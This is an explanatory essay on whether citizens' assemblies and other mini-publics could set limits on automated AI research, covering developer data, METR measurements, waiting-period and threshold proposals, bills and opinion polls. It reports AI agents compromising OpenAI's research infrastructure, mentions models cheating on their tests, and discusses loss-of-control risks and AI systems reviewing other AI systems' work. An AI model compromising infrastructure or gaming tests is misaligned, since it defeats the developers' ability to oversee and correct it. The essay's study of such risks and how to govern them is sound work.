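# Can public deliberation set acceptable limits on automating AI research?

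## What is automated AI research, and what is a mini-public?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the engineering and research that produce new AI systems, with people doing less of the work or none. At frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, it went from a novelty to a daily routine in under two years. If the trend continued to its end, it would lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each generation of AI systems would design and build the next.

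A mini-public is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to resemble a population. Its members learn about a public question, deliberate and report. Public bodies have used mini-publics since the 1970s, for matters ranging from local planning to constitutional reform. Whether a mini-public could set acceptable limits on automated AI research, both legitimately and competently, depends partly on what developers are handing over to AI and partly on what a few dozen or a few hundred citizens can do in a few weekends.

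### How developers make a new model

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training. The program first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, receives scores and is adjusted toward whatever scored well. There is no fixed recipe for training, so someone has to guess which change to the data or the method might help, write the code to try it on a small scale, start the run, fix crashes, test the result and work out whether the improvement is real. Developers then use the ideas that work in the large, very expensive training run that produces the next product.

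OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's internal work, divides AI research into six phases, following the research group Epoch AI: decide what to work on, design the experiment, build the code and datasets, run the training and tests, analyze the results, and communicate them. The extent of automation varies greatly between phases. OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents (AI programs that can run code and carry out multi-step tasks) and found that in January 2026 most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

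By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in the research organization, up from less than one before June. Agent hours are a poor measure of how much useful work gets done, though, and people still intervene often. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

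OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November figures show how much that direction matters. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. They scored 79% on checks of training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

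### How much faster the work goes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the fullest public account of the coding side of automated AI research, *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

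Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, since people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

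Even a real fourfold gain per person would not make models improve four times as fast. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go, a rule called Amdahl's law. If coding takes up 60% of a project and becomes eight times faster, the project still needs 40% of its old time for the other work and 7.5% for coding, so it goes only about 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

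That made-up example is close to the one outside estimate. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate.

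### Doing the work and choosing the work

When people set the goal and the scoring in advance, Claude already gets better results than most humans. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Another trial concerned whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

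Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the human's choice. It favored the model's proposal in 51% of cases for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

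Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, so this result doesn't show that AI now has better research judgment than people. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge was also a Claude model, which is a reason for some caution. The more useful finding is the rise of 13 points in five months on an unchanged test.

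### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of the overall trend. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

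Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours. It also does not mean that an agent can replace 12 hours of a professional's ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR's human testers start them with no more context than a new hire or a freelancer would have.

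The horizon has grown exponentially. Anthropic reports that it was about four minutes for the Claude of March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, and that the doubling time fell from seven months to about four. At the shorter doubling time, the length of task grows about eightfold in a year, instead of a little over threefold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

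The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google recorded on their own staff's work, and at 80% reliability the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. Anthropic has released less data of this kind, and one reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

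Judgment, again, probably explains some of the gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check whether something was worth studying. The time horizon is good evidence that capability on checkable tasks is rising very fast, but much weaker evidence about what share of a developer's work AI could take over tomorrow.

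### From assistant to full RSI

Automation is a matter of degree, and what people can still check shrinks as it grows.

When AI is an assistant, a researcher asks for a piece of code, reads it and decides whether to use it. Anthropic's staff worked roughly like this between 2023 and 2025, copying snippets from a chatbot into their text editors. Human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what AI systems do, takes almost no extra work here because a person already reads every line.

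Further along, people set the goals and judge the results, and AI agents do nearly everything in between. The big developers are now somewhere in this range. People can still check the goal, the tests and the final result, and they can stop a run, but they can't read everything the agents produce. Anthropic has responded to its review backlog with an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they merge. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat site. The reviewer is useful, but it also means that one AI system is checking another's work while people rely increasingly on samples and alarms.

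Full RSI needs no human work. Anthropic expects that most human effort would move to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. What people could verify is an open question. They would have measurements and reports about models that no person had designed, and many of these would be generated by the systems they were trying to check. Anthropic concedes that the tools needed to tell whether such a process was going well may be impossible to build.

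Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) would not necessarily mean runaway acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labor, which adds to the total research effort, which yields better models. Progress keeps speeding up only if this loop is strong enough without ever more computing power, and experiments use a great deal of it. Davidson read METR's assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence for runaway acceleration, which he still calls "far from inevitable".

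### Why some want limits and others do not

People who want limits worry chiefly about losing control of AI. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend, and Anthropic describes how such faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. People who want limits also worry that AI will advance too fast for safety research and for legislatures, courts and employers, which take years to adapt. OpenAI, which aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

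One argument against limiting automated AI research is that it could delay useful work. Systems that can do AI research could probably also speed up medicine and other sciences, and they could work on AI safety, so a limit might hold back the defenses along with the danger. A limit also restrains only the developers who obey it, so if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones take the lead. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would likely be good, but that one which only lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Another objection, based on Naam's numbers, is that agents which still struggle with ordinary office work do not call for emergency rules. With a doubling time of about four months, that objection may not hold for long.

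All of these disagreements are partly about values. Engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk of losing control is worth accepting for earlier medicines, or who should bear that risk, so a mini-public could help answer these questions.

### How a mini-public works

A mini-public begins with a mandate, which consists of a question and a promise from the commissioning body (usually a government, parliament or public agency) about what it will do with the answer. The wording of the question strongly affects how specific the answer has to be. "How should companies manage automated AI research?" can be answered with general good intentions, whereas "Under what conditions, if any, may a developer let AI systems train a successor without a person approving the run?" requires something closer to a rule.

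Organizers then draw the members by lot, a method called sortition, usually with quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. In the learning phase that follows, members read briefing material and hear and question experts and advocates who disagree with one another. In many designs, they can also request additional witnesses. On automated AI research, they would presumably hear from developers, outside evaluators, safety researchers and people who think the worry is overblown.

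Most of the deliberation happens in small groups, often of fewer than ten people, each with a facilitator who keeps confident members from crowding out quieter ones. The groups bring their ideas back to a meeting of all the members, who compare, merge and revise them. In most formats, the members then write recommendations with reasons, often vote on each one, and sometimes record a minority view. Finally, the commissioning body responds. If it responds seriously, it goes through the recommendations one by one and says which it accepts, which it rejects and why.

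Four formats account for most of what people mean by the term.

| Format | Size | Length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Often 50 to 200 people | Several weekends, usually spread over months | Written recommendations, usually with votes |
| Citizens' jury | Often 12 to 30 people | A few days | A verdict with reasons |
| Consensus conference | Usually 10 to 25 people | Preparatory weekends, then a public conference of about three days | A joint report by the lay panel |
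| Deliberative Poll | Often several hundred people | Usually one weekend | Survey results from before and after, usually set beside a control group |

The choice between these designs matters for a question about AI research. A Deliberative Poll, designed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, has a large enough sample to estimate statistically what the public would think if it had time to learn about the issue and discuss it. But participants answer a fixed questionnaire, so they cannot propose a rule that its writers had not thought of. In a consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology developed in the 1980s, the lay panel sets the questions for the experts, which helps when the experts disagree about what the problem is. A citizens' jury is quick and cheap, but with 20 members, a slightly different draw might have produced a different verdict. An assembly takes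 the longest and can work out the most detailed conditions.

### Who decides now

At present, AI developers set the limits on automating AI research, mostly under policies they wrote themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI made these decisions itself, and it also chose what to do with the idle machines. When it placed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week in the workloads it analyzed, and extra work on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

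Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research and judges for itself whether its models have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR could do nothing about that disagreement except publish it, after Anthropic had exercised its right to redact.

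The law adds little so far. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but each developer decides what its framework permits, and Congress has passed no law limiting automated AI research. OpenAI writes that whether and how to proceed toward RSI must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", and Anthropic writes that people outside AI companies should take part in the deliberation. In the posts where they say this, neither company commits to abide by what the public decides.

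## What limits could citizens be asked to set?

People who want to restrain automated AI research have proposed waiting periods, capability thresholds and bans. Each leaves questions open, such as how long a wait should last or who could lift a ban. A mini-public would be most useful for the questions that depend on what people value.

### A wait between models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a US law built on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As Parekh summarizes them in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), developers would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would slow the use of each new model to build its successor,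 and capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not kept up. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

The waiting period is the part aimed at RSI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Amodei thinks full RSI would be dangerous for any company to attempt, and wants a line somewhere between it and routine uses of AI, such as writing code that filters data.

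Suppose a company finishes training such a model on March 1. Under a 90-day rule, it could keep using its older models to write research code, but it could not use the new one for that work until May 30. The rule alone would not stop the company from selling the new model in the meantime.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Safety and security work is exempt, so the new model can still look for flaws in the company's systems during those two weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. The article attributed the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors and competitors.

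Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how long the rule would delay automation, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. The model assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All of these estimates are highly uncertain.

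### Thresholds

Developers' own safety policies set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company must act. In their 2025 policies, the three leading American developers described automated research in three different ways. Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind had one threshold for models that had made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for models that could replace, at roughly the same cost, any Google team working to improve AI.

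OpenAI's "high" level was a model that helped each of its researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Its "critical" level was either a superhuman research agent or a sustained speedup that cut the time needed for a generation's worth of improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Crossing most of these thresholds calls for stronger security measures and safeguards. At its critical level, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate ones.

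These definitions are hard to compare. A model could do a junior researcher's job without speeding up the whole company, because computing power or human review might still slow the work. A company can also reach a given speedup without having any one model that can replace a person. Each company also judges for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold.

AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published with two other organizations during the UN General Assembly in September, calls on governments to draw on the companies' limits to set "a common, independently verified threshold". An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems, including those used only inside the company, met safety requirements. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings. The signatories also want governments to open negotiations on international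 thresholds, but they do not say where any threshold should lie.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* began from the finding that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest limiting only the research activities likely to pose severe risks, and moving the freed talent and computing power into safety work and useful applications. They think concrete thresholds could help people with different forecasts agree. Someone who doubts that AI will ever reach a given level of automation loses little by accepting a rule that applies only at that level.

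Lifland would rather cap the computing power that developers may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is, though someone still has to decide how high to set the cap.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the best-known document in this debate, sets no limit. In it, 1,386 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They want the option to slow down but don't say when anyone should use it. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is also open-ended, referring to "some point in the future". Members of Congress responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which, according to the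 Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the federal standards agency NIST track AI self-improvement.

A mini-public could add a good deal by considering how fast is too fast. The employees are asking for a way to slow down, and the monitoring bill would provide a way to measure speed, but neither the request nor the bill specifies a limit.

### Bans and what would lift them

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could face up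 to 20 years in prison, and MeriTalk reports that a court could order an offending company to dissolve. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act deals more directly with automated research. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The ban's reach would depend on how the law defines "recursively self-improve". A broad definition would outlaw what developers do every day, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, while a narrow one might cover nothing that exists yet.

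California may move sooner. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that state lawmakers introduced a package in December 2026 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Amodei writes that a federal bill should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A state legislature could therefore commission a mini-public on its own moratorium without waiting for Congress.

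Some limits would affect much more than automated research. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) explains a March 2026 bill that would halt data centers. Fist and Khan object that this would slow AI research but also withhold computing power from every other use of AI. They expect more such proposals if a crisis arrives before anyone has prepared a narrower limit.

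Someone has to decide when each of these bans ends, and the bills mostly leave that to officials. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, would give the public a say. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would allow people to refuse even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe, perhaps because they did not want to live alongside one.

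But the signatories do not say how to measure buy-in. A majority in an opinion poll, a referendum and a vote by a citizens' assembly are all plausible tests, and they could easily produce different results. An assembly would at least show what people thought after hearing from the scientists, which matters if the public is supposed to understand what it is consenting to.

### Fact and value in the waiting rule

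Enough evidence could settle a judgment of fact, but two people could agree about all the evidence and still differ on a judgment of value. Most parts of the waiting rule require both kinds of judgment.

| What the rule must settle | Kind of judgment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests show that a model is stronger | Fact | Evidence can show which scores predict usefulness in AI research |
| How much stronger is "much stronger" | Both | Tests give the size of a jump; people must weigh a missed danger against a needless wait |
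| Who measures it | Both | Skill and access are matters of fact; how much independence to demand is not |
| How long the wait lasts | Both | Evaluators know how long their tests take; the price worth paying is a matter of value |
| Who may lengthen or waive it | Mostly value | It decides who answers to the public, though only some bodies could act in time |

The word "significantly" in Amodei's proposal could create a loophole, depending on how it is defined. Suppose the wait applies only when a model scores at least 10% higher than the previous one. A developer could then build five models in a row, each scoring 9% higher than the last, and raise the score by 54% in total without waiting. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait would close this loophole. In his projections, Lifland assumes that every small improvement counts, an assumption he calls generous.

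Citizens are unlikely to spot a problem like this unless a witness points it out, and they shouldn't be expected to design the fix. But they can say whether they would rather have a rule that sometimes delays a harmless model or one that sometimes lets a dangerous model through. Experts can then set the percentage to match.

Amodei's outline already calls for outside testing, and AI Safety Connect's signatories want auditors to control its scope. Independence matters because, as Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Amodei's moral concerns and commercial interests do not align, so the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. Karpf points out that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. However, the people who understand a model best are usually the ones who built it, so citizens deciding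 who should measure could reasonably accept somewhat less expertise in return for more independence, or the reverse.

The length of the wait has attracted the most argument. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that even if humanity had six more generations of Claude before losing control, a 14-day wait at each would add only 84 days. Häggström wants developers to stop altogether, whatever their competitors do. Lifland also wants a pause, but calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practicing. Both expect the wait to add weeks or months, and both think that is far too little. They disagree more about how much credit a small step deserves than about the facts, and further modeling would not settle that disagreement.

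The power to waive the waiting period could undo all the other limits. Amodei would let an agency extend the wait, but a law would probably also need to allow waivers in emergencies, such as when a hospital network is under attack and only the newest model can find the flaw. Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work covers some such cases, but better ways of catching a model that cheats on its tests, for example, make the model not only safer but also more useful and easier to train further. Someone will have to rule on cases like this, and it matters a great deal whether that person works for the developer.

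### What a delay is worth

Delay has a downside. In September, Amodei (2026) recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father had died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, but he still argued for slowing down.

A simple sum shows how the two sides could balance. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose that a 90-day delay in AI progress costs 250,000 lives because cures arrive 90 days later, and that extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by some amount *p*, it saves *p* × 8.2 billion lives on average. It breaks even when:

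*p* × 8,200,000,000 = 250,000

*p* = 250,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 32,800. If the chance of extinction were 1%, the delay would have to lower it to 0.997%.

The answer doesn't depend much on the estimate of lives lost. Roughly 15 million people die worldwide in 90 days, so in the example AI would prevent about one in sixty of those deaths. If it would prevent all of them, the break-even point would still be only about 0.18 percentage points. The length of the delay doesn't change the answer much either. On Lifland's figures, a 60-to-90-day waiting rule would postpone the automation of most white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If cures were delayed by as much, the number of lives lost would rise to between about 290,000 and 420,000, and the break-even point to about 0.004 or 0.005 points.

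By this arithmetic, anyone who thinks a delay would cut the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point should accept it under all but the most extreme assumptions about cures. But a delay might not lower the risk at all. If careful developers waited while a careless one caught up, the chance of extinction might rise, and a rise of 0.003 percentage points would mean another 250,000 deaths on average. No one can measure a change that small in either direction. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. Citizens cannot settle that dispute, and a vote among them would not be evidence about it.

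Citizens could supply other inputs, such as how much weight to give each death and whether to count people who would never be born. Experts have no special standing on either question. The sum counts a patient who dies waiting for a cure the same as one of the billions who would die in an extinction. Some people would give more weight to the patient, who is certain to exist and whose death follows from a deliberate decision to wait. If they counted each such death ten times, the break-even point would rise to 0.03 points. Others would add the generations who would never be born after an extinction, which could push the break-even point down almost to zero.

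The sum also leaves out disasters short of extinction, though Amodei worries about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It leaves out pain, poverty and lost freedom. It also doesn't account for who would bear the harm of waiting, which would fall on people who are already ill, while everyone would share the added safety.

If a 90-day delay passes the test, the next 90 days may pass it too, and so on until a further delay would reduce the risk by less than one part in 32,800. Some would take that as a sound argument for a very long pause. Others would conclude that the reasoning is flawed if it lets tiny, unmeasurable probabilities multiplied by enormous stakes outweigh any ordinary human need. A mini-public asked to set a limit would have to take a position on this ethical dispute, if only implicitly.

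Members could set a conditional rule without putting a number on the risk. For example, they could say, "We accept a wait of up to 90 days if most independent assessors believe it makes a catastrophe less likely, and we want it shortened if they come to believe the wait helps less careful developers." Experts would then judge whether the conditions held. Such a rule would be much more useful to a legislator than "safety should come first".

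### Which tasks suit an assembly

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks in governing AI: stating what society values and how much risk it will bear, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterward whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue argues that citizens' assemblies suit the first and last tasks. Diagnosis needs speed, specialized knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. An emergency also leaves little time to deliberate, but an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do.

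The argument about emergencies is persuasive, and it could apply to a bill already before Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). No assembly could meet in time to decide on such an order, but one could say beforehand how long an order may last without review, what the secretary must tell the public, and whether hospitals that depend on the system should get a warning.

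Stating values and working out policy are harder to separate than Xiyue suggests. In Xiyue's own example, the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, members started with a long-term emissions target and turned it into concrete proposals while deliberating about fairness, which involved a good deal of policy design. The waiting rule also mixes the two, because people can hardly say how long a wait they would accept without learning what testers could do in 30 days that they could not do in 14. An assembly confined to values might endorse both "caution" and "progress", which would leave every hard choice to the agency.

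In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure, and the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. This incident is a harder test of Xiyue's scheme. Under the scheme, an assembly would have decided in advance what a company must show before restarting. Engineers would have found out what went wrong, and the assembly would later have judged whether OpenAI had acted properly.

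That last judgment depends on what caused the problem. A two-week pause might have been ample if the cause was one faulty setting, but recklessly short if the agents had learned a general habit of breaking out. Members could not tell which from the length of the pause, so they would have to rely on somebody's technical account. Xiyue is right that they should not produce that account themselves, but they could make it a condition that someone independent of the developer produces it. Otherwise, their verdict on the company would rest on the company's own account.

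## What has the public already said about the pace of AI?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, the polling center of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans also thought it was too fast. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

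Neither organization campaigns on AI, and AP-NORC recruits its panel at random instead of relying on people who sign up to take surveys, so the finding is probably sound. But it gives little guidance on where to set a limit. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might accept a 14-day wait between models or want a permanent ban.

### Pauses, bans and standards

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, whose Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition, published a more detailed survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, for which the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe, so at least a third must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterward,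 but the survey doesn't show which policy they would choose if they could have only one.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban therefore depended on the alternative, though the answers are consistent, since a voter can rank standards first, a ban second and no rules last.

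The institute, which studies AI policy and does its own polling, also wrote the options. It said the standards included guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control, which few people would oppose. Its respondents came from panels that people join voluntarily.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should have to show that they can control AI "smarter than humans" before they build it. That requirement is close to the ban that only 21% preferred to standards, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Part of the gap may come from the threshold, because "smarter than humans" sounds further off than "more powerful than today's". The format probably matters too, since people can agree with a statement without giving anything up. Quoting the 82% without the 21% could therefore mislead readers about support for a moratorium.

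### How firm are these opinions?

Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of how people would judge particular proposals. People will usually answer a question they have never considered, and its wording may influence their answer. About half of Bryson Gillette's respondents had thought about the long-term effects of AI with some frequency, and just under half knew that AI can already deceive people. The firm had to explain "superhuman AI" before asking about it.

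The survey's explanation of superhuman AI described recursive self-improvement (RSI) without using the term. It included systems that would improve their own capabilities and design even better AI, possibly going from expert level to superhuman within months or weeks. After reading this, 64% of adults said that such AI should not be developed at all, or not until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. But the explanation also covered scientific discovery, military planning and global shipping, so the result doesn't show how much of the opposition was to AI that builds AI.

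Two of the risks on the firm's list were closer to the automation of AI research. For expert-level AI, 59% thought that "systems improving without human permission" was a good reason not to develop it. For superhuman AI, 64% said the same of systems improving beyond human intervention. However, today's developers give their agents permission, and we can't infer from the wording what people would think of an AI system that does most of the research while a person approves the main steps.

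In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to compare pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Choosing between proposals made it harder for people to favor everything at once. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

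Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature. Respondents in every country favored safety, although the preference was not statistically significant in China. Neither American nor Chinese respondents preferred international rules to national ones, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes public opinion will push the two leading AI powers into a treaty.

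The experiment concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not in research. Lundgren and Tallberg also expect opinions to change as people experience the technology. They compare AI with nuclear energy, where accidents and other prominent events have strongly affected attitudes to regulation. A poll taken before the first serious AI accident could therefore be a poor guide to opinion afterwards.

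Public support for AI rules has held up after people heard the arguments against them. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side. Between 59% and 69% found each argument against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79% ended up wanting a government test before anyone could use AI programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and health care. In a similar survey in 2024, the figure was 81%.

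That is encouraging for anyone who wants to act on public opinion. But respondents read the arguments alone and could not question anyone. Testing a hiring program is also a much smaller step than delaying the next generation of AI.

### Forums with company partners

Mini-publics give people time to reconsider their first answers, and AI companies have supported several. James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford ran most of these as Deliberative Polls.

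In 2023, Meta's Community Forum on generative AI brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab, they met by video in groups of ten and questioned panels of competing experts. The topics included whether a chatbot should seem human, whether it should draw on a user's past conversations, and whether romantic relationships with one are acceptable. Each country also had a control group, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of news everyone saw. Participants' views of AI became more positive, especially among those who had been unfamiliar with it.

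Another Deliberative Poll, on AI in the public sector, had a similar result. Its participants considered the use of AI in placing refugees, helping welfare recipients into work and deciding on parole. Compared with a control group, they became more supportive of these uses after learning about the cases.

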